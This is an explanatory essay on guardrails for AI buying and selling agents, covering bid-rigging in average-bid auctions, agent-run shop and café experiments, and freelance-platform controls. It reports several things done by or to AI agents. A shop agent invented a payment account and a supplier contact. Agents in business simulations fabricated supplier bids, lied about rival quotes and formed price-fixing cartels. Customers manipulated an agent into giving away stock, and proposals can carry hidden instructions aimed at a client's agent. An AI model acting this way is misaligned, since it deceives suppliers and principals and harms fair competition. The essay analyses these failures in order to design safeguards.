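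Firms bid by offering a discount on the ceiling price. Suppose the ceiling is €100,000 and five firms offer discounts of 10%, 12%, 14%, 18% and 30%. The rule works as follows:

1. Set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts, rounded up. With five bids, that means one at each end, which leaves 12%, 14% and 18%.
2. Take the average of the rest, which is 14.7%.
3. Average only the remaining discounts above 14.7%. There is just one, so the threshold is 18%.
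4. Award the contract to the highest discount below the threshold, which is 14%.

The winner receives €86,000. In a first-price auction, where the biggest discount wins, the firm offering 30% would have done the job for €70,000 if the buyer had judged its offer reliable.

Suppose the firm offering 18% secretly controls the firm offering 10%, and has it offer 28% instead. The middle three discounts become 14%, 18% and 28%, which average 20%. Only 28% is above that average, so the threshold rises to 28% and the 18% offer wins. The 28% offer had no chance of winning and was made only to raise the average. Using the median instead of the average wouldn't prevent this, because the same change moves the median from 14% to 18%.

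Firms in Turin did this on a large scale, and called such offers "supporting bids". In 2008, a court ruled that eight cartels, with 95 firms in total, had rigged the city's roadwork auctions between 2000 and 2003. Their members made up at most a tenth of the firms in the market but won about 80% of the auctions in the surrounding region.

A group could control the result with few bids. In one of Conley and Decarolis's examples, 43 independent firms offer discounts between 17% and 18%, the usual winning range in Turin. A group with seven bids can guarantee a win by offering 18.1% once and at least 56% six times.

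The rigging probably saved the public money. If every firm made one independent bid, in theory none would offer a discount, because any firm that offered more than the others would be excluded. The contract would then go to a random firm at the full ceiling price. Colluding groups broke this pattern, and the average winning discount in 802 later auctions was 13%. Honest firms were worse off because they won less often and for less money.

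Conley and Decarolis developed two tests to find such groups. One checks whether certain firms enter the same auctions unusually often, and the other checks whether their bids shift the average more than comparable firms' bids do. The tests found evidence against seven of the eight cartels, and the eighth had rarely coordinated its bids.

A marketplace could run the same tests on selling agents, and might need them more. An Italian firm that wanted an extra bid had to find a partner or set up a company with a different majority shareholder and its own qualifications. If a seller can open another agent account in a few minutes, it can move an average with almost no money or effort.

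### What happened when the lowest price won

After the Turin cartels came to light, the city and the surrounding county switched to first-price auctions in 2003. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compared them with similar public bodies that still had to use the average-bid rule. The table shows the estimated effects of the switch:

| Measure | City of Turin | County of Turin |
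|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | Rose by 12% to 14% of the ceiling price | Rose by about 8% |
| Cost overruns | Rose by 4% to 7% of the ceiling price | About a third of the city's rise, not statistically significant |
| Delays in the work | Rose by 19% to 39% of the contract's length | About a third of the city's rise, not statistically significant |
| Time to award the contract | 24 to 34 days longer | 35 to 59 days longer |

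In the city, cost overruns offset between a third and a half of the initial saving. The final cost still fell by about 8% of the ceiling price in both places, or roughly €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on performance, because the effects on overruns and delays were not statistically significant in some of Decarolis's checks.

The wait was longer partly because engineers checked whether the cheapest offers were realistic. The county spent longer on these checks and had fewer problems afterward, which suggests they helped, although it also had less money to cover overruns. Decarolis put the extra cost of the engineers at no more than about €19,000 per contract, well below the saving.

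Small towns found the checks harder because they employed few engineers. They complained when later reforms made first-price auctions more common, and in 2011 Italy allowed the average-bid rule again for all contracts up to €5 million. Decarolis recommended a shared office to check bids for many public bodies. A marketplace for AI agents could offer small buyers the same service.

The average-bid rule is also bad at finding the best supplier. Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimated that it fails to select the lowest bidder in two-thirds of cases. Buyers may therefore find a band around other sellers' bids useful for deciding which offers to question, but they should not use it to choose the winner or reject anyone automatically.

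Buyers can also consider a supplier's past work alongside price. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a large Italian utility that began scoring suppliers' work and counting the scores when it awarded contracts. Suppliers' average performance rose from 25% to 90% of audited items. A supplier cannot improve such a score just by bidding differently, though a marketplace would have to stop sellers with bad scores from returning under new names.

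### An AI shopkeeper

Tender rules assume that the buyer knows what it needs, and this assumption may be their weak point when the buyer is an AI agent. The best-documented example is a small shop in a San Francisco office, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had a Claude model choose the stock, find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

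The first phase lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model's worst loss came from tungsten cubes and other metal novelties, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid. It also gave away stock, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of its supplier. Anthropic reported that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

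The agent's limit on quantity was only in its instructions, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. According to Willison, the *Project Vend* prompt gave the shop's capacity as about 30 of each product and instructed the agent not to order "excessively" more.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and let the agent see what each item had cost. It also made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, but the agent still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

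Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. An approver should be a person, ordinary software with fixed rules, or at least a model that has shown it can refuse.

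Determined customers could still get around the system. Wall Street Journal journalists testing it persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### A café with 6,000 napkins

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. By mid-May, the agent had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the spending went on setup, so these figures don't show how much the agent wasted.

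The agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines. Andon Labs told the Associated Press that earlier orders had probably dropped out of the text the model could process at one time (carried in The Star as *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, 2026). Requiring the agent to check a record of purchases kept outside the model before each order would address this directly.

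PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that the agent placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, which the staff thought would make them explode.

The table sorts the mistakes from these experiments by whether a limit on price or quantity would have stopped them.

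| Mistake | Would a price or quantity limit stop it? | Other check needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 napkins | Yes, if each product has its own limit | None |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Yes, a minimum selling price | None |
| Goods given away | Yes, if the minimum also covers refunds and credits | None |
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Not if each order is small | A cap on the number of orders |
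| 120 eggs and no stove | It would only reduce the waste | A list of products the café can use |
| Invented payment account | No | A fixed list of verified accounts |
| Invented supplier contact | No | Contact details from an independent source |

The sums were small, but a factory's agent could make the same mistakes with much larger orders. A person also needs to keep both lists in the last column up to date, and the agent should not have permission to edit them.

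### Bad terms at a good price

Contract terms can do more harm than a bad price. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed buying onions in January at a price set in advance. The two agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. At $260, the deal was too small for any reasonable spending cap to block, but another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts in onions.

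A supply contract can commit the principal to spending far more than the first invoice shows. Suppose an agent normally buys 200 parts a month at $10 each, and a supplier offers them at $9 if the agent signs for three years. The first invoice is only $1,800, but signing commits the principal to spending $64,800. Any spending cap or approval threshold should therefore count the full commitment, including automatic renewals and the cost of leaving early.

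The best-known field evidence on software that negotiates such terms comes from Walmart. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article, co-written by Walmart managers, describes a pilot in Canada in which a chatbot from the firm Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. It saved Walmart an average of 1.5% and extended Walmart's payment terms to an average of 35 days.

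The pilot shows that suppliers will deal with software, but it doesn't show whether skilled human buyers would have got better terms. The chatbot negotiated over a narrow set of terms, which gave it much less room for error than an AI agent that can draft its own contract has.

More capable agents have a different problem, which is that they may fabricate bids. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 test, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and late deliveries (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*). Each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

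Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar behavior in another model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These simulations reward only profit, so they may exaggerate what the models would do in a real purchasing department.

A price limit won't catch a false quote, because the lie makes the price look better. The principal may still face a legal claim or lose a supplier's trust. A messaging system could block claims about a rival's price unless the agent attached the actual quote, much as the advertising standard AAMP records where a price came from. This would be easier if the agent had to use a form for price claims, since software can't reliably spot every hint about a rival's price in ordinary prose.

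### Guardrails for one-off deals

When each purchase is unique and the parties negotiate in private, there is no market price to set a price band around and no shared order book on which to halt trading. Fixed spending caps still work, but a cap high enough to let an agent buy a $20,000 machine also lets it spend that much by mistake. The principal can reduce that risk by committing in stages and keeping the option to withdraw.

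Staged approval divides the decision into steps. For the machine, a person could approve the specification before the agent contacts anyone. Once the agent has found a supplier, someone would check through an independent source that the company and its bank account exist. A person would then read the final contract. The principal can also pay in stages, with 10% due on signing, 40% on delivery and the rest after a test. If the wrong model arrives and the contract allows rejection on delivery, the principal loses at most the $2,000 deposit.

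Approval only helps if the approver looks at the right things. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor's shopping agent that put 72 eggs in a cart in November 2026, although eggs weren't on the list. The price was normal, so the investor checked out without noticing the eggs. An approval screen should therefore highlight any difference between the original request and the order. Ordinary software could do this without asking the agent to explain itself.

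A cooling-off period delays when a deal becomes binding, or lets the buyer withdraw for a short time afterward. EU public buyers have to wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of most larger contracts and signing, so that losing bidders can object. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover business buyers or goods made to order. A firm that uses a buying agent will therefore often have to negotiate a right to cancel.

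The most that such a right is worth to the principal is roughly

e × c × S

where e is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, c is the chance that someone notices in time, and S is the sum that canceling would save. Suppose 3% of an agent's $20,000 purchases are mistakes, reviewers catch two-thirds of them within a week, and canceling saves $15,000. The right is then worth 0.03 × 2/3 × $15,000 = $300, or 1.5% of the price. If nobody reviews the purchases during that week, c is close to zero and the right is worth almost nothing.

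Suppliers need protection too. If canceling is free, an agent can reserve goods from five suppliers and drop four of them, which ties up stock that other buyers need. A modest cancellation fee discourages this, as does a limit on how many reservations an agent can hold at once. The supplier should also wait until the cancellation period ends before cutting material to size or starting custom work.

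Some purchases can't wait a week while the buyer reconsiders. A café that needs bread the next day can instead approve a standing order in advance, with a fixed bakery and a maximum number of loaves. The agent can then reduce the order on quiet days, and if it misses the deadline for changes, the bakery delivers the usual amount.

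## Freelance platforms: pay floors, bid limits and mass applications

On a freelance platform, the seller is usually one person offering their own time. An AI agent's mistake can cost someone a week's income, whereas in procurement it may leave a firm with excess supplies. Dozens of people may also compete for a $100 job, so the number of bids can cause as much trouble as their prices.

### From job post to payment

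*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes how hiring works on Freelancer.com, where clients posted 1.1 million jobs in fiscal 2024. A client posts a short description and a range of acceptable bids. Each interested worker sends a written proposal and a bid, which for a fixed-price job is the total they want. The platform ranks the applications, mostly by the workers' reputation and past performance, and the client chooses one worker or none. The chosen worker has 46 hours to accept. Large jobs can have milestones, each with its own payment. The client and worker rate each other at the end.

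An AI agent can act for either the worker or the client. A worker's agent might bid $40 for $400 worth of work, or apply for 1,000 jobs that the worker can't do. A client's agent might choose the wrong person, or hire three people for one job because it never registered the first acceptance.

### What the platforms let agents do

Upwork, another large platform, bans unapproved automation. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* applies the ban to any script, browser extension or outside service that sends requests, collects data or acts faster than a person could. Users can apply for a key that lets approved software connect to Upwork, but that software still may not spam proposals or invitations. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent block.

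Upwork also has a trial program for outside AI agents, with terms that took effect on June 30, 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an agent may search for jobs and view profiles without asking. It may draft a proposal, message or job post, but the user must confirm the draft before it goes out. The user must log in to Upwork to do anything that creates a contract or moves money. Anything the agent writes must carry a label that other users can see, and ConductAtlas notes that Upwork may remove unlabeled messages.

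Confirmation is a strong guardrail when people make a few large decisions, but it weakens when they make many small ones. A freelancer who approves 200 drafts a day probably reads very few of them, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed a window full of warnings. Upwork also limits how many invitations clients can send, and its ChatGPT app checks how many a client has left before sending another.

The platforms also offer their own writing tools. Freelancer.com introduced one in April 2023 that generates a proposal in one click, and Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* describes a similar assistant on Upwork. Banning outside bots therefore doesn't keep machine-written proposals off a platform.

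### An experiment with minimum pay

A pay floor is a price band with only a lower limit. The best evidence on its effects comes from Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2017), which reports a randomized experiment on almost 160,000 hourly job posts in a large online labor market. Three-quarters of the posts had no minimum wage, and the rest had a randomly assigned minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour.

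A worker who bid below the minimum saw a message asking for a higher bid, but the message didn't give the minimum. Leaving it out was meant to keep bids from bunching at the floor, as credit card rates once bunched at legal ceilings. Neither clients nor workers knew about the experiment.

Across all jobs, the $4 floor raised the average wage of the people hired by about 15%. It also reduced the share of posts that led to a hire by two percentage points, from about 35%. The effects were stronger in low-paid work (figures are approximate):

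| Floor | Chance of a hire, jobs likely to pay $5 or less | Hourly wage, administrative jobs | Hours worked, administrative jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −2.5% | +15% | −15% |
| $3 | −5% | +25% | −20% |
| $4 | −10% | +40% | −20% |

Hours fell much more than hiring did. Some clients may have cut back on the work they wanted, but many also chose different people.

### Why a floor changes who gets the job

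A client who pays by the hour still cares about the cost of the whole job. If a worker charges w dollars an hour and completes y units an hour, a job of Y units costs

w × Y / y

Suppose the job is to enter 1,000 records. Ana charges $2 an hour and enters 50 records an hour, so she would take 20 hours and cost $40. Ben charges $5 an hour and enters 100 records an hour, so he would take 10 hours and cost $50. The client hires Ana. With a pay floor of $4 an hour, Ana would cost $80, so the client hires Ben instead. Ana then earns nothing from the job, while the hourly wage rises from $2 to $5 and the hours worked fall by half.

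Horton's results fit this pattern. In low-paid work, the people hired under the $4 floor had previously earned about 15% more per hour than those hired without a floor. If past pay is a good guide to productivity, this shift explains about half the fall in hours. Wages also rose because some workers bid more and still got the job.

After the experiment, the platform imposed a $3 minimum on everyone. Clients again shifted toward workers with higher past wages, and people who had been bidding less than $3 became much less likely to find work. The share of posts that led to a hire did not fall, but the published version of the study, Horton (2025), reports a large drop in the number of posts for jobs that the floor would probably have affected.

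A platform-wide floor is therefore a poor way to catch an agent's pricing mistakes. A $3 floor would block a bid of 20 cents an hour that should have been $20, but not a programmer's bid of $5 that should have been $50. The median wage in administrative work was about $4, so a floor high enough to block the $5 bid would shut out most data entry. A minimum rate that each worker sets, and that the worker's agent can't change, would catch more mistakes without shutting out other workers.

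### When anyone can write a good application

Agents may do more harm with bids that look reasonable. Clients used to learn something from a well-written proposal, because the worker had to read the job post and think about it to write one. Galdin and Silbert tested whether this was still true, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them.

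The researchers had an AI model score more than 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18 for how well each fit the job. They also used click records to estimate how long each worker spent on the application.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote proposals that fit the job better. If hired, they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Clients seemed to know that a tailored proposal was a good sign, since a tailoring score one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by about $26. But the average application took only about a minute and a half, so software didn't have to save workers much time to make this sign unreliable.

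By mid-2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals from the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took less time scored higher. A high score no longer predicted a good result, and its value to the worker had fallen to about $15. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterward, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that clients considered only about 12 of them before and 17 after.

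These comparisons can't separate the loss of information from other changes. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals gave clients no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the lost information by bidding less.

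The simulation removes the information completely, whereas real clients still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual effect by then may have been smaller. But ratings can't easily replace that information, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

A price band can't detect the harm from mass applications, because every bid may be at the going rate. A check on one agent's applications can't detect it either if the agent is sending exactly what its principal wants. Clients who can't tell the applicants apart lose out, as do the good workers they overlook.

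### Charging for each application

One remedy is to charge for applications. Upwork requires workers to spend tokens called Connects to submit proposals, including those submitted by an agent. Each job post shows how many Connects a proposal needs (Upwork, *About Connects*), and each Connect costs $0.15 (Upwork, *Connects Calculator*). Dubey (2026), in *Upwork Alternative*, puts the usual requirement at 6 to 16, so a typical application costs between $0.90 and $2.40.

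Suppose a job brings a worker $100 after other costs, and AI software can write an application for one cent. One worker's agent sends 1,000 applications, and 1 in 200 succeeds. Another worker uses the same software to apply for 20 carefully chosen jobs and wins 1 in 10.

| Fee per application | Cost of 1,000 applications | Gain from 1,000 applications (5 jobs) | Gain from 20 applications (2 jobs) |
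|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $490 | $200 |
| $0.10 | $110 | $390 | $198 |
| $0.90 | $910 | −$410 | $182 |
| $2.40 | $2,410 | −$1,910 | $152 |

A fee of 10 cents multiplies the cost of mass applications by eleven but still leaves them profitable. They stop paying at about 49 cents. In general, an application is worth sending only if

chance of winning × gain from the job > fee + cost of writing

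The worker's token balance also caps total spending. If an agent with 100 Connects gets stuck in a loop, it can waste $15 before it has to stop, provided it can't buy more.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines a large online labor market that began charging workers to apply for jobs. Workers sent fewer bids, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into standing out. They also became more cautious, applying less often to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. An AI agent would respond the same way only if it weighed the fee against its chances of being hired; otherwise it would keep applying until its balance ran out.

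Fees are hardest on newcomers. A beginner with a 1% chance at a job worth $50 gains an average of $0.50 from applying, which is less than even the $0.90 fee. The platform also keeps the fees, so it may set them to raise revenue instead of to improve matches. Refunding the fee when a client never opens the application would reduce both problems.

Workers can also pay to stand out. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, studied a market where workers bid tokens for one of the top three places in a client's list. Some clients saw their usual list, with no sign of who had bid. Even with these clients, applications that workers had tried to promote were about twice as likely to lead to a hire, which suggests that workers bid when they knew they were a good match.

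Promotion itself raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 41%. About four-fifths of that came from the higher position and the rest from a label showing the client that the worker had paid. Clients didn't hire more people or get better results, so promoted applicants got jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. Payment might still restore some of the information that cover letters have lost, but not if agents promote every application automatically.

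### Caps and deadlines

A platform can instead limit how many applications a job receives. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, tested a soft cap that hid a job from new applicants after 50 applications or five days unless the client clicked a button to keep it open. The cap reduced applications by 11% but did not detectably change the chance of a hire or the quality of the match.

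With AI agents, however, a cap on applications per job could start a race to apply first. Half the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later data arrived within nine minutes of the job post. Agents could fill all 50 places in seconds, before a person had finished reading the description. A cap on each worker, such as 20 applications a day, makes the agent choose which jobs to apply for and doesn't reward speed. It works only if the platform can stop people from opening extra accounts.

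Collecting bids until a deadline also removes the advantage of speed, as in a batch auction, but the client might then receive 1,000 proposals at once. The platform could check for near-copies before the deadline. Galdin and Silbert treated a proposal as copied if it differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker, but an AI agent can easily reword each one. Deadlines therefore work best with a fee or a cap on the number of proposals each worker can send. For urgent work, such as repairing a website, the client should be able to set a deadline only minutes away.

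Clients could also give three or four finalists a short paid test instead of relying on the cover letter. The test would show more about their ability than any proposal. Paying each finalist $10 might be worthwhile for a $300 job but not for a $30 one.

### What a halt would cost

If agents flooded a platform with applications, its operator might consider stopping all hiring until the flood passed. Freelancer.com's figures for 2024 average about 3,000 new jobs and more than $350,000 in payments a day. A halt would only delay most of that work, but a delay can still leave someone unable to pay the rent, and some clients would go elsewhere.

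A halt should therefore cover as little as possible. Existing contracts, messages between clients and workers, and payments for finished work can continue while new applications are paused. If agents connect through a separate channel, as in Upwork's trial, the operator can close that channel and let people keep applying by hand. Agents posing as people could still apply, so the operator would need to detect them.

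Detection also produces false positives. Upwork warns that harmless browser extensions, including some that refresh a page on a timer, can trigger a restriction, and the company makes no exceptions for productivity tools. A freelancer who earns $200 a day would lose $1,000 in a five-day suspension. The platform should let suspended workers finish and collect payment for current jobs, and have a person review appeals within a day or so.

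### When a client's agent hires or dismisses by mistake

Some marketplaces allow AI agents to hire people. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* lets agents pay people for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a storefront. The site lists more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the work is done.

Escrow protects a worker whose client can't or won't pay, but it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. Upwork's trial terms make users responsible for their agents' actions as if they had acted themselves, so a client should find it hard to refuse payment by arguing that its agent hired the wrong person. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, similarly makes users responsible for any automation tool they use.

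Milestones limit how much unpaid work is at stake. Suppose a $400 translation has four equal milestones, and the client puts $100 in escrow before each one starts. The client's agent cancels by mistake halfway through the third. The translator has already received $200 and has a claim on $50 of the $100 in escrow. Without milestones, all $250 of the completed work would be in dispute. Either way, the translator loses the remaining $150 of work and may have turned down another job to take this one. A fixed cancellation fee paid by the client would cover part of that loss.

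Freelancer.com charges a fee for help with disputes, which could discourage a worker from pursuing a $50 claim. If the client's agent caused the dispute, the client should pay the fee.

A bad rating can do more lasting damage than a lost payment. The platform ranks applicants mainly by reputation, so one mistaken review could push a worker down the list for every later job. Ratings and dismissals should need a person's approval, as contracts and payments do, and the platform should remove a rating if the client can't support it.

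Workers whom an agent wrongly rejects have even less recourse, because they have no contract and may never learn why they lost. Proposals can also contain hidden instructions that lead a client's agent to favor the sender. The platform could record which applications the agent read and how it ranked them, and have a person regularly check a sample of the rejections.
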